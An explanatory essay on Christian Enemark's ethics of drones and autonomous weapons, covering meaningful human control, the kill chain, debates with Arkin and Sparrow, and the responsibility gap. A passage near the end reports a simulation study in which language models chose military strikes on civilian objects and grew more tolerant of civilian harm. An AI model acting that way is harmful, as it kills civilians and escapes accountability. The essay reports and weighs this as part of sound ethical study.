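# Christian Enemark on autonomous weapons, responsibility and human control

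## How did Enemark get from remote-controlled drones to weapons run by AI?

Christian Enemark is Professor of International Relations at the University of Southampton and works on the ethics of war, arms control and the politics of global health. He has written about armed drones since 2011 and, more recently, about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Enemark thinks that humans should make the moral decisions in an attack, whereas some defenders of such weapons expect machines to commit fewer atrocities than soldiers do, because machines feel neither fear nor anger. He would still allow some use of AI in weapons, and much of his writing on the subject is about which tasks a machine may take over, and on what conditions.

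Enemark's first book on drones was *Armed Drones and the Ethics of War* (2013). From 2018 to 2023 he led DRONETHICS, a project on the ethics of drone violence funded by the European Research Council. In those years he edited *Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2021), wrote *Moralities of Drone Violence* (2023) and submitted *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems* (2023) as written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry. AI became prominent in his work only late in the project. In the University of Southampton's *Publications* list for the project, the titles on autonomous weapons before 2023 belong to Thompson Chengeta, a research fellow on the team. Enemark was writing about moral injury among drone operators, police drones, and strikes that fit neither war nor policing. His two texts from 2023 are his main statements on AI in weapons so far, and according to the University of Southampton,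 he is now working on a book about military robots with human characteristics.

### Four concepts of drone violence

Enemark began with the ethics of killing from a distance. *Armed Drones and the Ethics of War* opens with the death of Baitullah Mehsud, leader of the Pakistani Taliban, in August 2009. Two missiles from an American drone hit his father-in-law's house, killing Mehsud and 11 other people. The decision reportedly came from almost 7,000 miles away, and the operator would have watched the house on live video for hours or days beforehand. Enemark asked whether killing at no risk to the killer still counts as war. This matters because people accept killing in war that they would call murder anywhere else, and he saw mutual risk as part of what distinguishes war from other killing. He accepted that drones are in some respects an ethically better way to fight, but thought their growing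 use might in time do more harm than good.

That book already discussed automated killing in its last chapter before the conclusion, "Autonomous drones and post-human war". The introduction, however, frames the whole inquiry around risk and describes a drone controlled by a person at a console with a joystick.

Ten years later, Enemark takes a broader view. He complains that people who argue over drone strikes often talk past each other because the labels they choose already imply a moral judgment. Nobody thinks an assassination can be good, whereas a war can be just. He wants to establish what kind of violence a strike is before judging it. His opening example is the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani and nine others near Baghdad airport in January 2020. US officials described it as both a defensive act and justice for past crimes, which would have to be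 judged by different standards.

Enemark sorts drone violence under four concepts. The first is warfare, where the just war tradition applies and a soldier may kill an enemy for being a combatant, regardless of what that enemy is doing. The second is law enforcement, where force must be justified by what a person is doing or has done, and killing is much more restricted. The third is "tele-intimate" violence, his term for killing someone after watching that person closely through a drone's camera. His concern here is that the operator may suffer moral injury, a lasting and disabling conviction of having done wrong. The fourth is devolved violence, in which some or all of a weapon's functions have passed from humans to AI. He applies the standard of meaningful human control to this kind of violence, meaning that human control over a weapon is real and not nominal. Exactly what counts as meaningful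 control is disputed.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan rejects this division of morality. He holds that the same justifications for killing apply in war and outside it, and that what counts is who is in the right. Enemark answers that it is easy to tell who is in the right when a robber attacks a pedestrian, but very hard in a war, where each side claims justice for itself. McMahan could accept this point about what people can know without giving up his principle. The fourth concept does not depend on this dispute, because the question of whether a person or a machine should make the decision arises even if there is only one morality.

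The four concepts also overlap. A strike may be war, law enforcement or a "grey" case in between, and it may also be tele-intimate or devolved. Enemark gives the grey cases their own chapter, and in his chapter on AI he sets different limits for war and for policing.

### From distance to devolution

The idea of remoteness connects drones to AI in Enemark's work. The University of Southampton describes DRONETHICS as a study of violence with weapons that are "radically remote" from their immediate users, either because the users are extremely far away or because functions have been handed over to AI.

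A drone operator on another continent is far from the victim but still chooses whether to fire, and can answer for that choice. With AI in the system, a human could stand beside the weapon and have no part in the choice. Enemark mentions two systems that aren't drones, Israel's Iron Dome and the US Navy's Phalanx, which shoot at incoming missiles under minimal human supervision. If no person chose to fire, there may be a responsibility gap, where a wrong has occurred but it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for it.

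In practice, controlling drones from a distance does encourage handing control to software. Video and control signals can take several seconds to travel by satellite, so the US government has had to station crews near the runways abroad to handle take-offs and landings. Onboard software would avoid that delay. Involving operators less would also be one way to spare them moral injury. Some people in the US Air Force wanted to go further early on. In 2014 Michael Byrnes, an officer with over 2,000 hours of experience on Predator and Reaper drones, proposed an aircraft that would find and destroy enemy aircraft without a remote pilot. In 2020 an algorithm repeatedly beat a trained F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights, in a contest organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

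Enemark gives two reasons for expecting armed forces to put AI into drones before most other weapons. Control of the air protects everything on the surface, so armed forces will pay for any advantage there. The sky is also fairly empty, so a mistake by an experimental system there would probably hurt fewer people than the same mistake on the ground.

Other writers speak of humans "delegating" powers to AI. Enemark prefers "devolving" because it better describes something that comes in degrees, and he illustrates it with the United Kingdom. The UK government has devolved health and education to the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland but kept defence and foreign policy. Devolving everything would amount to granting independence. Partial devolution can be the final arrangement or a stage on the way to full self-government. Similarly, a weapon system has many functions, and AI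 may perform one, some or all of them.

The choice of word matters less than Enemark suggests, since people often delegate only part of a task. The analogy is useful for its list of powers, which replaces one question about a whole machine ("is it autonomous?") with smaller ones about who does what. But the analogy fits badly in one respect, because the Scottish government consists of people who can answer for what they decide, and Enemark denies that AI can ever do that.

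### The attack sequence and four pressures towards AI

To show where functions might pass to AI, Enemark takes over the US Air Force's "kill chain", the sequence of steps before and after a strike:

- **Find:** pick out a target in surveillance data or other intelligence.
- **Fix:** get its exact coordinates.
- **Track:** follow it until the attack happens or someone decides against it.
- **Target:** choose a weapon for the desired effect, and weigh the value of the target and the weapons available.
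- **Engage:** use the weapon.
- **Assess:** find out, again from intelligence, what the attack did.

Humans could do all six steps in the chain, or software could do the first three and leave the rest to humans. Enemark is concerned with AI in the critical functions, those that most directly enable violence, chiefly selecting and engaging targets. He has no serious ethical worry about AI that handles takeoff, navigation or landing. Selecting and engaging targets are hard to match to single steps in the chain. The step called "target" is largely about weapons, and by the time it begins, someone or something has already picked out the person or object to be attacked.

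Enemark gives four reasons why a commander might want to hand some of this work to AI. The first is that a drone has no pilot on board but needs a large number of people on the ground, and the US Air Force has sometimes struggled to recruit and keep them. The second is that software could steer a drone away from an incoming missile faster than a pilot could, an advantage that matters more if the enemy has AI too. The third is that a drone that depends on a satellite link may crash or fail in its mission when the link breaks. The fourth is that drone cameras collect far more video than analysts can watch, a problem Enemark calls self-inflicted. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to automate the processing of drone footage. Google was a partner until 2018, when its employees objected on moral grounds to helping with drone strikes.

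Enemark says these reasons make the wish understandable, but he does not treat them as a justification. Their effects on human control also differ greatly. Software that saves staff by landing the aircraft still leaves a person to decide whether to fire. But if a drone can continue an attack after losing its communications link, nobody can call it off.

Enemark uses "AI" to mean a "narrowly intelligent machine" that takes over one specific function from a human. Artificial general intelligence would be a single system with human-level intelligence that runs a complex combination of functions. Enemark calls this "highly speculative" and sets it aside both in the book and in his evidence to the Lords inquiry, where he appeals to "the current and foreseeable state of AI research". His method depends on this assumption. If a weapon is an assembly of separate tools, he can ask whether a human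 should be doing each tool's job. A single system that ran the whole chain would be much harder to divide up in this way.

### The dispute over "autonomous"

Governments have been discussing these weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. In December 2016 its member states set up a formal group of experts, which has met since late 2017. Enemark thinks progress has often stalled because states could not agree on what "autonomous" means.

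The US government has since 2012 applied the word to a weapon that can, after activation, "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross adopted a similar definition in 2021. This takes in some weapons that already exist. The Israeli-made Harpy, for instance, flies over a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then crashes into the source and explodes, with no need for a link to an operator. British military doctrine of 2017 asked for far more: an autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of deciding on a course of action without human oversight. Probably nothing in service meets that description. It would seem to cover only weapons under the control of some very sophisticated future AI, and Enemark presumes that the Ministry of Defence had such machines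 in mind when it gave the assurance that Britain neither operates lethal autonomous weapons nor plans to develop them. (He calls the American definition the narrower one in the book and the broader one in his evidence. The systems it covers are the same in both.)

He complains that this quarrel distracts from the more important question of what states should permit and why. He thinks qualifiers make things worse, and asks which half of a "semi-autonomous" weapon is autonomous and whether that half is the one that matters morally. A government may defend a weapon as "not fully autonomous" even though AI has taken over enough of its functions to leave human control too weak. In a seminar for the Royal Australian Air Force, he argued that the word "lethal" is misleading too, because a drone that shoots down missiles uses violence and needs limits even though it isn't meant to kill anyone. He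 would therefore stop looking for the point at which a weapon becomes autonomous, and instead ask whether humans keep meaningful control of each system.

This helps, but it does not remove the problem. A treaty has to specify which weapons it covers, and Enemark himself advised the British government to bring its definition closer to the American and Red Cross ones. His preferred term, "meaningful human control", has the same problem. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* points out that, in some uses, the term comes close to being a definition of fully autonomous weapons under another name.

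Meaningful human control has still gained support in diplomacy. According to the Lieber Institute, more of the states that favour treaty restrictions were asking for it as a requirement at the expert group's session in March 2023, the month of Enemark's evidence. The UN General Assembly then made autonomous weapons a separate agenda item and called for a report, a step that *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* welcomes as notable. The Secretary-General's report of July 2024 contained some preliminary indicators of what meaningful human control would involve. The convention's next review conference was due in November 2026.

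## Should a machine decide whom to kill?

Enemark sees two camps in the argument over autonomous weapons. Consequentialists judge a weapon by its results, and would accept a machine's decisions if they led to less wrongdoing. Deontologists hold that only a moral agent may make those decisions, meaning someone who can make moral judgements, act on them and answer for the result. Enemark cites Vincent Boulanin and colleagues, who find the same split over the laws of war. On one reading, those laws require human beings to evaluate and judge, while on the other, armed forces may use any mix of people and machines as long as the effects are lawful.

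Enemark is in the second camp. He often presents its arguments as those of "opponents" of autonomous weapons, but he also advised the British government to reserve moral decisions for humans and to avoid describing AI as an artificial moral agent.

### Arkin's case for the machine

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, makes the best-known case on the other side in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He begins with how soldiers behave, citing a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or by needlessly damaging property. About 17% agreed with treating all non-combatants as insurgents. 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels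 of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels.

A robot feels no anger and has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target's identity is certain, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot first. It could carry sensors that see through walls and combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Arkin adds that a robot need not distort new information to fit existing expectations, a failing that he thinks helped cause the USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, which might deter some of those crimes.

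Arkin expects robots to behave better than soldiers, but not perfectly. He lists "daunting problems" still to solve, including how to tell combatants from non-combatants. In a later article he calls the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable" but recommends autonomous weapons only in limited circumstances. These include specialised missions, such as countering snipers or guarding a perimeter, where the machine needs to meet moral standards only in the situations it was designed for.

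This is a serious argument, but the survey shows only that people fail, not that machines would do better. Arkin's own list of reasons why civilians die in war also includes genocide, collective punishment and killing civilians to help the war effort. These are often policies, not acts of fear or anger, and a machine without anger would still carry them out if someone programmed it to. Arkin's case is therefore strongest for armed forces that want to obey the law but whose soldiers sometimes break it.

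### Enemark's replies about outcomes

Before discussing who decides, Enemark argues against Arkin that total harm could rise even if each attack caused less unjust harm. AI could speed up attack and defence until humans no longer understood what was happening, causing conflicts to escalate.

Whether this would happen is hard to know. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022) points out that nobody can say whether the United States and the Soviet Union would have gone to war without nuclear weapons. He adds that a rise in the number of wars would not show how many of them were just. Scholars have since given the question more attention, and *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war. According to *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars*, a RAND study of July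 2025 concluded that AI may, on balance, strengthen international stability. Enemark has identified a risk that Arkin's argument leaves out, but the risk is too uncertain to defeat that argument.

Enemark's second reply is that if machines only have to beat humans, they could get worse and still pass if human conduct declined. He thinks the machines might even cause the decline, because people who stop making moral decisions may lose the skill. Arkin could avoid most of this problem by fixing the standard, either at what the law requires or at today's rate of violations, but he would still be comparing robots with soldiers as they are rather than as they could be. Enemark's third reply is that AI isn't the only way to reduce injustice. Arkin himself attributes war crimes partly to poor training, unclear orders and weak leadership, all of which an army can improve with or without robots.

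Enemark accepts that claims about future outcomes are hard to settle. His main objection is that a machine cannot make the decision at all.

### From seeing a rifle to judging a person

The principle of discrimination permits attacks only on legitimate targets. Defenders of autonomous weapons often treat discrimination as a task for sensors. Software could learn to avoid a red cross or small people, who are probably children. It could distinguish an unarmed civilian from a motorcyclist with a machine gun, or detect AK-47 rifles and treat whoever holds one as hostile.

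Enemark argues that in each case the software detects a physical feature as a proxy for a moral one. The shape of a rifle does not show what kind of person is carrying it, or for what purpose. Someone has to judge that by interpreting the situation, using learned ideas and lived experience. He concludes that "genuinely moral discrimination by AI alone is impossible".

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, gives examples of this difficulty. In many conflict zones men carry weapons as a matter of honour. An old tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on. A badly wounded soldier lying alone is not a legitimate target, but may look much like a soldier lying in ambush.

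Yet Sparrow draws a more limited conclusion from them than Enemark does. There are few civilians in submarine warfare, and aircraft and tanks have distinctive shapes and radar signatures. In such settings, he says, existing systems can reliably tell military objects from civilian ones, and autonomous weapons might do it better than people. He still sees a problem with recognising an enemy who has surrendered or is out of action.

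The disagreement shows that Enemark makes two claims. One is that a machine will misidentify people. Whether it does depends on the place and the technology, and better sensors can overcome this objection. The other is that even a machine that always picked the right target would not be discriminating morally, because it would have made no judgement.

### Can a machine weigh lives against military gain?

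Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military gain. For a machine to compute this, a programmer would list the possible decisions, the results each might have, how likely each result is and how much it is worth. The machine would then compare the totals. Enemark objects to including worth in the calculation, because a human life and a military objective are different kinds of value with no common unit. Someone has to judge what each is worth in the circumstances, and he thinks a machine "capable only of computation" cannot do that.

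Sparrow adds that the gain itself is hard to estimate because it depends on whether there are other ways to achieve the objective, whether the chance to attack will come again and how the enemy will respond.

Enemark doesn't address the problem that if lives and military aims share no common measure, a human commander lacks one too. Armed forces also already use numbers for this judgment. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapts its measure of civilian harm from a "non-combatant casualty value" in military doctrine. The lack of a common measure therefore cannot show that humans get the answer right and machines get it wrong. It may show that when no calculation can settle a question, it matters more that whoever decides can give reasons and answer for the choice.

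### The claim about moral properties

Both arguments depend on a premise from metaethics, the study of what morality is. An ethical naturalist thinks moral properties can reduce to physical ones. A hedonist, for example, identifies goodness with pleasure. A non-naturalist thinks moral properties exist independently of the natural world and nobody can sense them physically. Enemark says calling AI a moral agent "necessarily relies" on the naturalist view. Sensors register only physical things, so the machine doesn't detect moral properties if they are more than physical.

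The premise does not support Enemark's conclusion. A soldier's eyes and ears also take in only light and sound. If non-naturalism is true, people must somehow get from there to a moral judgement, and the theory does not imply that a brain can do this and a computer can't. Most non-naturalists also accept that two situations cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way. A machine that tracked those other differences could in principle sort permissible attacks from impermissible ones, even without understanding what made them so. Naturalism would not prove Arkin right either, because a hedonist can consistently deny that a drone is a moral agent.

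Enemark left the metaethics out of his evidence to the Lords, and the argument is better without it. The remaining claim is about understanding, and Sparrow states it more convincingly. Knowing that a killing is murder requires applying ideas such as intention, rights and justice, and knowing why murder is a great evil requires a network of moral and emotional responses. No list of rules captures this understanding. However, *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, rejects the argument that autonomous weapons are wrong because nobody can codify moral reasoning and because machines cannot act for the right reasons.

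### Disobedience and mercy

Enemark also thinks good conduct is sometimes more than following rules. In a moral dilemma, obeying a rule and breaking it both lead to something bad. Sometimes a rule or order is wrong, and the right thing is to disobey it; he cites the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler. A soldier who is permitted to kill an enemy may also spare him out of compassion. Enemark says that if machines take over these decisions, there may be a "loss of moral opportunity", even if civilians are safer.

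Put that way, the argument sounds as if the purpose of war were to improve soldiers' character, which is a weak reason to accept more civilian deaths. Leveringhaus's better version starts from the person who might be killed. A soldier can refuse to fire at the last moment, but once someone has launched an autonomous weapon, nobody can change their mind. Arkin's article unexpectedly offers some support for this. He cites interviews with 400 American soldiers in the Second World War, which found that only 15% had fired at enemy positions although 80% had the opportunity. Historians have disputed the figure. Arkin uses it to show how hard it is to make people fight, but every soldier who held back may also have spared somebody.

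The freedom to disobey also allows a soldier to commit a massacre against orders. Arkin's robots would lack that freedom, and whether this does more good or harm probably depends on whether their orders are lawful.

### If fewer innocents died

Even if the machine works and kills two civilians where soldiers would have killed three, Sparrow thinks this is the wrong comparison. Nobody would excuse a soldier who deliberately or negligently killed two civilians because other soldiers usually kill three. He argues that we owe civilians perfect compliance, and that it is reasonable to expect this of people even though they seldom achieve it. He is also unpersuaded by the reply that civilians might prefer robots, because they would be choosing between two threats that somebody else had forced on them.

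That is right about the soldier, but a commander who sends in a large force of young soldiers can also predict that some of them will do wrong. If such a prediction is enough to rule out using the robot, it is not obvious why the commander may still send the soldiers. Simpson and Müller (2016) show in *Just War and Robots’ Killings* that one can defend autonomous weapons without simply adding up deaths. Their test is whether the risks fall fairly on the people exposed to them. Leveringhaus accepts that saving enough lives could outweigh the loss of human agency, because an enemy combatant has no right to mercy, but he puts the burden of proof on those who want the weapons.

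This seems the most reasonable position. A machine's lack of moral judgement counts against letting it decide whom to kill, even when its targeting is accurate. If it were well established that such machines save many innocent lives, it would be hard to tell the families of the dead that this objection mattered more, but nobody has established that they do.

### Is it worse to be killed by a robot?

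Some opponents would refuse this bargain because they think killing by machine violates human dignity. Sparrow wrote in 2011 that it treats people "like vermin". In a reply to two critics, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), he compared it to spitting or urinating on people or mutilating their corpses, and called it disrespectful "to a much higher degree".

Enemark is unconvinced by the dignity argument. He asks why AI should make a killing more degrading, and suggests that all violence degrades a person who doesn't want to be harmed. He leaves the argument out of his evidence to the Lords. Leveringhaus reaches a similar view by comparing an autonomous weapon with a mortar. A mortar crew fires towards enemy positions without knowing who will die, and who does depends on where people happen to be. If that does not violate dignity, a machine's choice of one combatant over another does not either.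 Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), note that critics have struggled to explain what difference it makes whether the killer is a person or a machine.

Sparrow has a more careful argument than the comparison with spitting, and Enemark's discussion of dignity does not address it. It draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that, even in war, whatever we do to people intentionally must be directed at them as persons. If a robot decides to attack, no human being relates to the victim in that way. But Sparrow recognizes the obvious reply that the robot is only a tool and the officer who launched it did the killing. That officer is no further from the victim than one who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates.

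Sparrow then falls back on convention. What counts as mistreating a corpse varies between societies and over time, yet it is still wrong to do whatever one's own society regards as mistreatment. He reads public hostility to killer robots as a sign that most people see them as deeply disrespectful. He admits that relying on convention makes the case "(much) weaker" than critics might like, but thinks the case is strong enough to justify a treaty. It also makes the case depend on public opinion, which could change if people became used to the weapons.

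### What changes with general-purpose models

Enemark made these arguments about narrow AI, in which each tool performs one function. General-purpose language models are a different kind of machine, and Küsters and Conradie (2026) report in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that armed forces have already integrated them into their workflows in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another, so each of Enemark's arguments needs to be considered separately.

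The rifle example is now the most outdated, because it describes a detector that recognises only a shape. A general-purpose model can take in the image together with reports about the village and the local custom of carrying guns, and then give reasons for thinking that the man is a farmer. It may be wrong, but it can take context into account. The complaint about "moral arithmetic" also fits these models poorly, since they learn about morality from human writing rather than from a table of values. Sparrow could not imagine a computer making such judgements "short of" human-level general intelligence, so his version of the argument weakens as machines approach that level.

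Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on dilemmas about who should live and who should die. Larger models came closer to human preferences, with a tenfold increase in size cutting the distance by about a fifth. However, a choice that most people prefer may still be wrong, and these dilemmas were clearly defined, with the facts supplied.

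Drinkall's results are more worrying. He ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose military actions. All three attacked civilian objects. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90, and the models' tolerance for civilian harm rose as the crises went on. These models are well behind those of late 2026, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The large gap between Llama and Gemini suggests that such behaviour varies with the model, so the results are a poor basis for saying that machines can never do better.

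Enemark also claims that producing the right answer is not the same as judging, which no test score could refute. But then he needs to explain why the difference should matter to the people under attack. Since the machine is assumed to miss nothing, the reason has to be that nobody can hold it to account for a death. This applies to a general-purpose model as much as to a rifle detector.

General-purpose models may even strengthen the case for keeping the decision with humans. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) argues that agents built on language models appeal to armed forces because they take the initiative and interpret their goals, and that these same features exclude people from the decision. Someone using a rifle detector still has to work out what the rifle means, but if an agent has already done that, the person may have little to do except agree.

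## Who is responsible when a machine selects the target?

If a machine can't be held responsible for a death, either a human is responsible or nobody is. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the second possibility, known as the responsibility gap, in 2004, and Robert Sparrow used it in 2007 to argue against autonomous weapons. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, still counts this argument among the most popular objections in principle. Enemark accepts much of it but draws a different conclusion.

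### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine has reasons for the attack, perhaps a calculation that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and neither a targeting error nor confused orders are to blame. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when a machine does it.

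Sparrow starts from the premise that a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths in it. He argues that the least we owe an enemy is that somebody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill him, and that his family are entitled to know who decided and why. The rules of war depend on this too, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes without identifying a culprit. Sparrow accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame. He objects to weapons whose nature makes it "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible for the casualties, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

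The programmers are the first candidates for blame. Sparrow thinks it is fair to blame them only if they were negligent. If they told the buyer that the system might attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes over that risk. And if the system learns from experience, it may do things that the programmers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

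The commander seems a better candidate. An artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks the same holds for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But an autonomous weapon is supposed to choose its own targets. If it really does, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible for the result.

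That leaves the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold someone responsible only if we can imagine punishing them, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot's suffering moved us as a person's does, and if we would feel that we had seriously wronged the robot if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow believes that no machine will ever meet these conditions. A machine that did would be a person, so sending it to war in place of a human soldier would still put a person at risk of dying.

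Enemark concludes that using autonomous weapons is wrong because blaming the officer is unfair to the officer, while blaming nobody is unfair to the people the weapons kill.

### Is it really unfair to blame the commander?

Sparrow supports this conclusion by comparing autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child sent to assassinate someone may be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height. Yet the commander does not control the child, and the child is too young to bear full responsibility. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to remain in the same position for the foreseeable future, too independent for their commanders to be responsible for what they do but not independent enough to be responsible themselves.

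The comparison also suggests an objection to Sparrow's conclusion. Few people would excuse a warlord because the children he armed had acted on their own. It seems fair to blame him for a massacre they commit because he knew he could not control them. An officer who launches a machine knowing it may pick its own victims is in a similar position. Sparrow could reply that this is blame for recklessness, whereas the killing of the surrendering soldiers was deliberate and the officer neither ordered nor wanted it. Even then, the officer is responsible for something serious, so the gap in responsibility is narrower than Sparrow suggests.

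His argument also depends on a strong idea of autonomy. He says the machine "could" attack the wrong target in some sense that goes beyond unpredictability, and admits that the nature of this "could" must remain "somewhat mysterious". If "could" means only that nobody can be sure what the weapon will do, the comparison with artillery holds and the officer is responsible.

Sparrow has since narrowed the argument without withdrawing it. In his 2016 article on robots and respect, he calls it controversial and suspects that it needs a "richer and more demanding" idea of autonomy than the one he uses there. He says that at least some of the weapons then under development would probably have no agency and would arguably just transmit the intentions of the people commanding them. In the later *Robots and Respect Revisited*, he moves from autonomous weapons to autonomous military operations.

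This limits the argument's force against existing weapons. A missile that matches radar signals to a list has no aims of its own, so on Sparrow's terms its commander can be held responsible for it. The argument applies to machines that learn and act on something like beliefs and goals. AI agents that make their own plans fit that description better than the missiles of 2007 did, though it is still open to dispute whether they have agency in his sense.

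### Enemark on blame and scapegoats

Enemark agrees that AI cannot bear responsibility, and that punishing it would make sense only if it could suffer. He also accepts that there may be no human to blame. Designers may have an excuse if they built the software to adapt to its surroundings, and so may a commander who did not have it under effective control. The danger is that injustices then keep happening with impunity. Enemark borrows a phrase from Mukerji's *Autonomous Killer Drones* (2016) to describe this, saying that things would "just happen", though Mukerji himself rejects Sparrow's argument.

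Enemark also quotes a warning from Alex Leveringhaus that AI in armed drones could take us back to a "pre-Nuremberg world". Soldiers accused of atrocities used to say they had only followed orders. Leveringhaus expects a new version of this excuse, in which the accused blame the drone.

The warning is memorable, but the two excuses shift blame in opposite directions. A soldier who pleads superior orders blames someone who can be put on trial, while an officer who blames the drone is blaming his own equipment. It is somewhat encouraging that the law refused to accept the old excuse as a defence, because it could do the same with the new one. Whether that would be just depends on the case. Rejecting a plea of superior orders is fair when the soldier had a real choice, but an operator who could not understand what the software was doing, or could not stop it, had no such choice.

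Enemark recognizes this second danger. An army that wants to avoid the appearance of a gap can always find someone to blame, but he thinks the gap would remain. His example is a "predesignated scapegoat", a person who takes the blame for an AI's failure despite being clearly unable to understand it or intervene. Punishing this person would be unfair and would not remove the real cause of the wrong. He adds that the weapon would not truly be under control either, because the possibility of punishment would not restrain anyone else involved.

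This claim about restraint depends on the word "predesignated". Officers have less to fear if they know in advance that the blame will fall on a junior operator. If they know only that the army will punish somebody, they may become more careful, however unfair the system is. In his evidence to the House of Lords, Enemark leaves out the point about restraint and says only that the true source of the wrong would remain "unknown and unaddressed". This objection is more secure because it holds whoever takes the blame.

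### Does Enemark close the gap?

Sparrow sees the responsibility gap as a reason not to use the weapon at all. Enemark's conditions for meaningful human control include being able to blame somebody fairly for what the weapon does and having enough time to intervene. A weapon that fails the first condition is unacceptable as it stands, but its owners may be able to meet that condition by redesigning the weapon or using it differently.

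Sparrow and Enemark disagree less than this suggests. Sparrow accepts that requiring a human to approve every use of lethal force would avoid his problem in the short to medium term. But he doesn't expect the requirement to last, because of the same military pressures towards AI that Enemark describes. Once one country has weapons that work without supervision, the others will have a strong incentive to follow. Enemark treats these pressures as something governments can resist. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what armed forces will do, which moral philosophy cannot settle.

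Enemark may be removing the responsibility gap only by definition. If control counts as meaningful only when someone can fairly take the blame, then meaningful control never leaves a gap, but that leaves open how to achieve it. The reasoning may also be circular, because whether blame is fair depends largely on whether the person had control. His other conditions help, because an army can check, without first deciding whom to blame, whether an operator understands the system and has time to stop it. Once the army has done so, however, the condition about blame adds less than it seems to. It is mainly useful for making the army decide before a mission who will answer for what, and check that this person could do something about it.

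The condition does not help the people killed if a state ignores it and uses the weapon anyway. Enemark gives a reason to call the weapon unacceptable, but he does not identify anyone who is responsible for their deaths.

### A worked example: the strike nobody stopped

In an invented case, a drone patrols farmland near a front line. Its software tags a parked truck carrying irrigation pipes as a rocket launcher. A countdown on the operator's screen gives her six seconds to stop the drone from firing. She is dealing with two other alerts, sees nothing obviously wrong and lets the countdown run. The strike kills four farm workers. The manufacturer had warned the army that the software sometimes confuses pipes with launch tubes, but the commander sent the drone to a farming area anyway.

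Sparrow would probably excuse the programmers, because they disclosed the fault and the army accepted the risk. Enemark's view is harder to predict. He thinks it can be unfair to blame designers for what an adaptive system does, but the programmers knew about this fault. He also expects designers to give people a real chance to intervene, and whoever chose the six-second countdown may not have done so.

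Sparrow would probably blame the commander, because the software misidentified a truck much as a shell may go astray, and nothing suggests that it chose the truck in any richer sense. Enemark would find this harder, because he sees a problem in blaming commanders for software they did not effectively control, and six seconds gave nobody much control. Taken alone, that objection would let the commander escape blame by giving control away. But Enemark's principle allows a better answer. The commander did wrong by using the weapon there without adequate control, and would have done wrong even if nobody had died. It is less clear that Enemark would hold the commander responsible for the four deaths.

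**The operator.** In his evidence to the Lords, Enemark says that control may require time for a human to check whether AI has tagged a target correctly. This operator had a button but no real chance to use it well, so punishing her would make her a scapegoat. Blaming her would be fair if she had had two minutes and a clear picture of the pipes. Sparrow raises the same difficulty with a fighter pilot whose computer marks other aircraft as friend or foe. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible for firing if the marking is wrong. He leaves the question open, but raising it shows that he does not think a human veto always solves the problem.

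**The state.** Sparrow does not consider the state as a candidate for responsibility, and Enemark says little about it in this context. International law makes states responsible for what their armed forces do, so the families might receive compensation. That would not meet Sparrow's demand that somebody accept responsibility for the decision to kill. Holding the state responsible might better address Enemark's concern about the real cause, because the state can withdraw the drone, lengthen the countdown or keep the system away from farms.

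### Sharing responsibility

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) argues that there is no gap in moral responsibility, although there may be one in law or regulation. In his view, leaders who deploy a weapon they know, or should know, is unpredictable are responsible if it causes unjust harm. Designers, manufacturers and operators who knew it was unpredictable share the responsibility, so it may be a mistake to consider each candidate separately.

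Miller uses "collective responsibility" to mean responsibility that individuals hold jointly, not responsibility that belongs to a group as a separate entity. His example is a drone strike on a man burying a roadside bomb. A soldier reports the man, analysts study the video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each is individually responsible for their own contribution and jointly responsible with the others for the killing.

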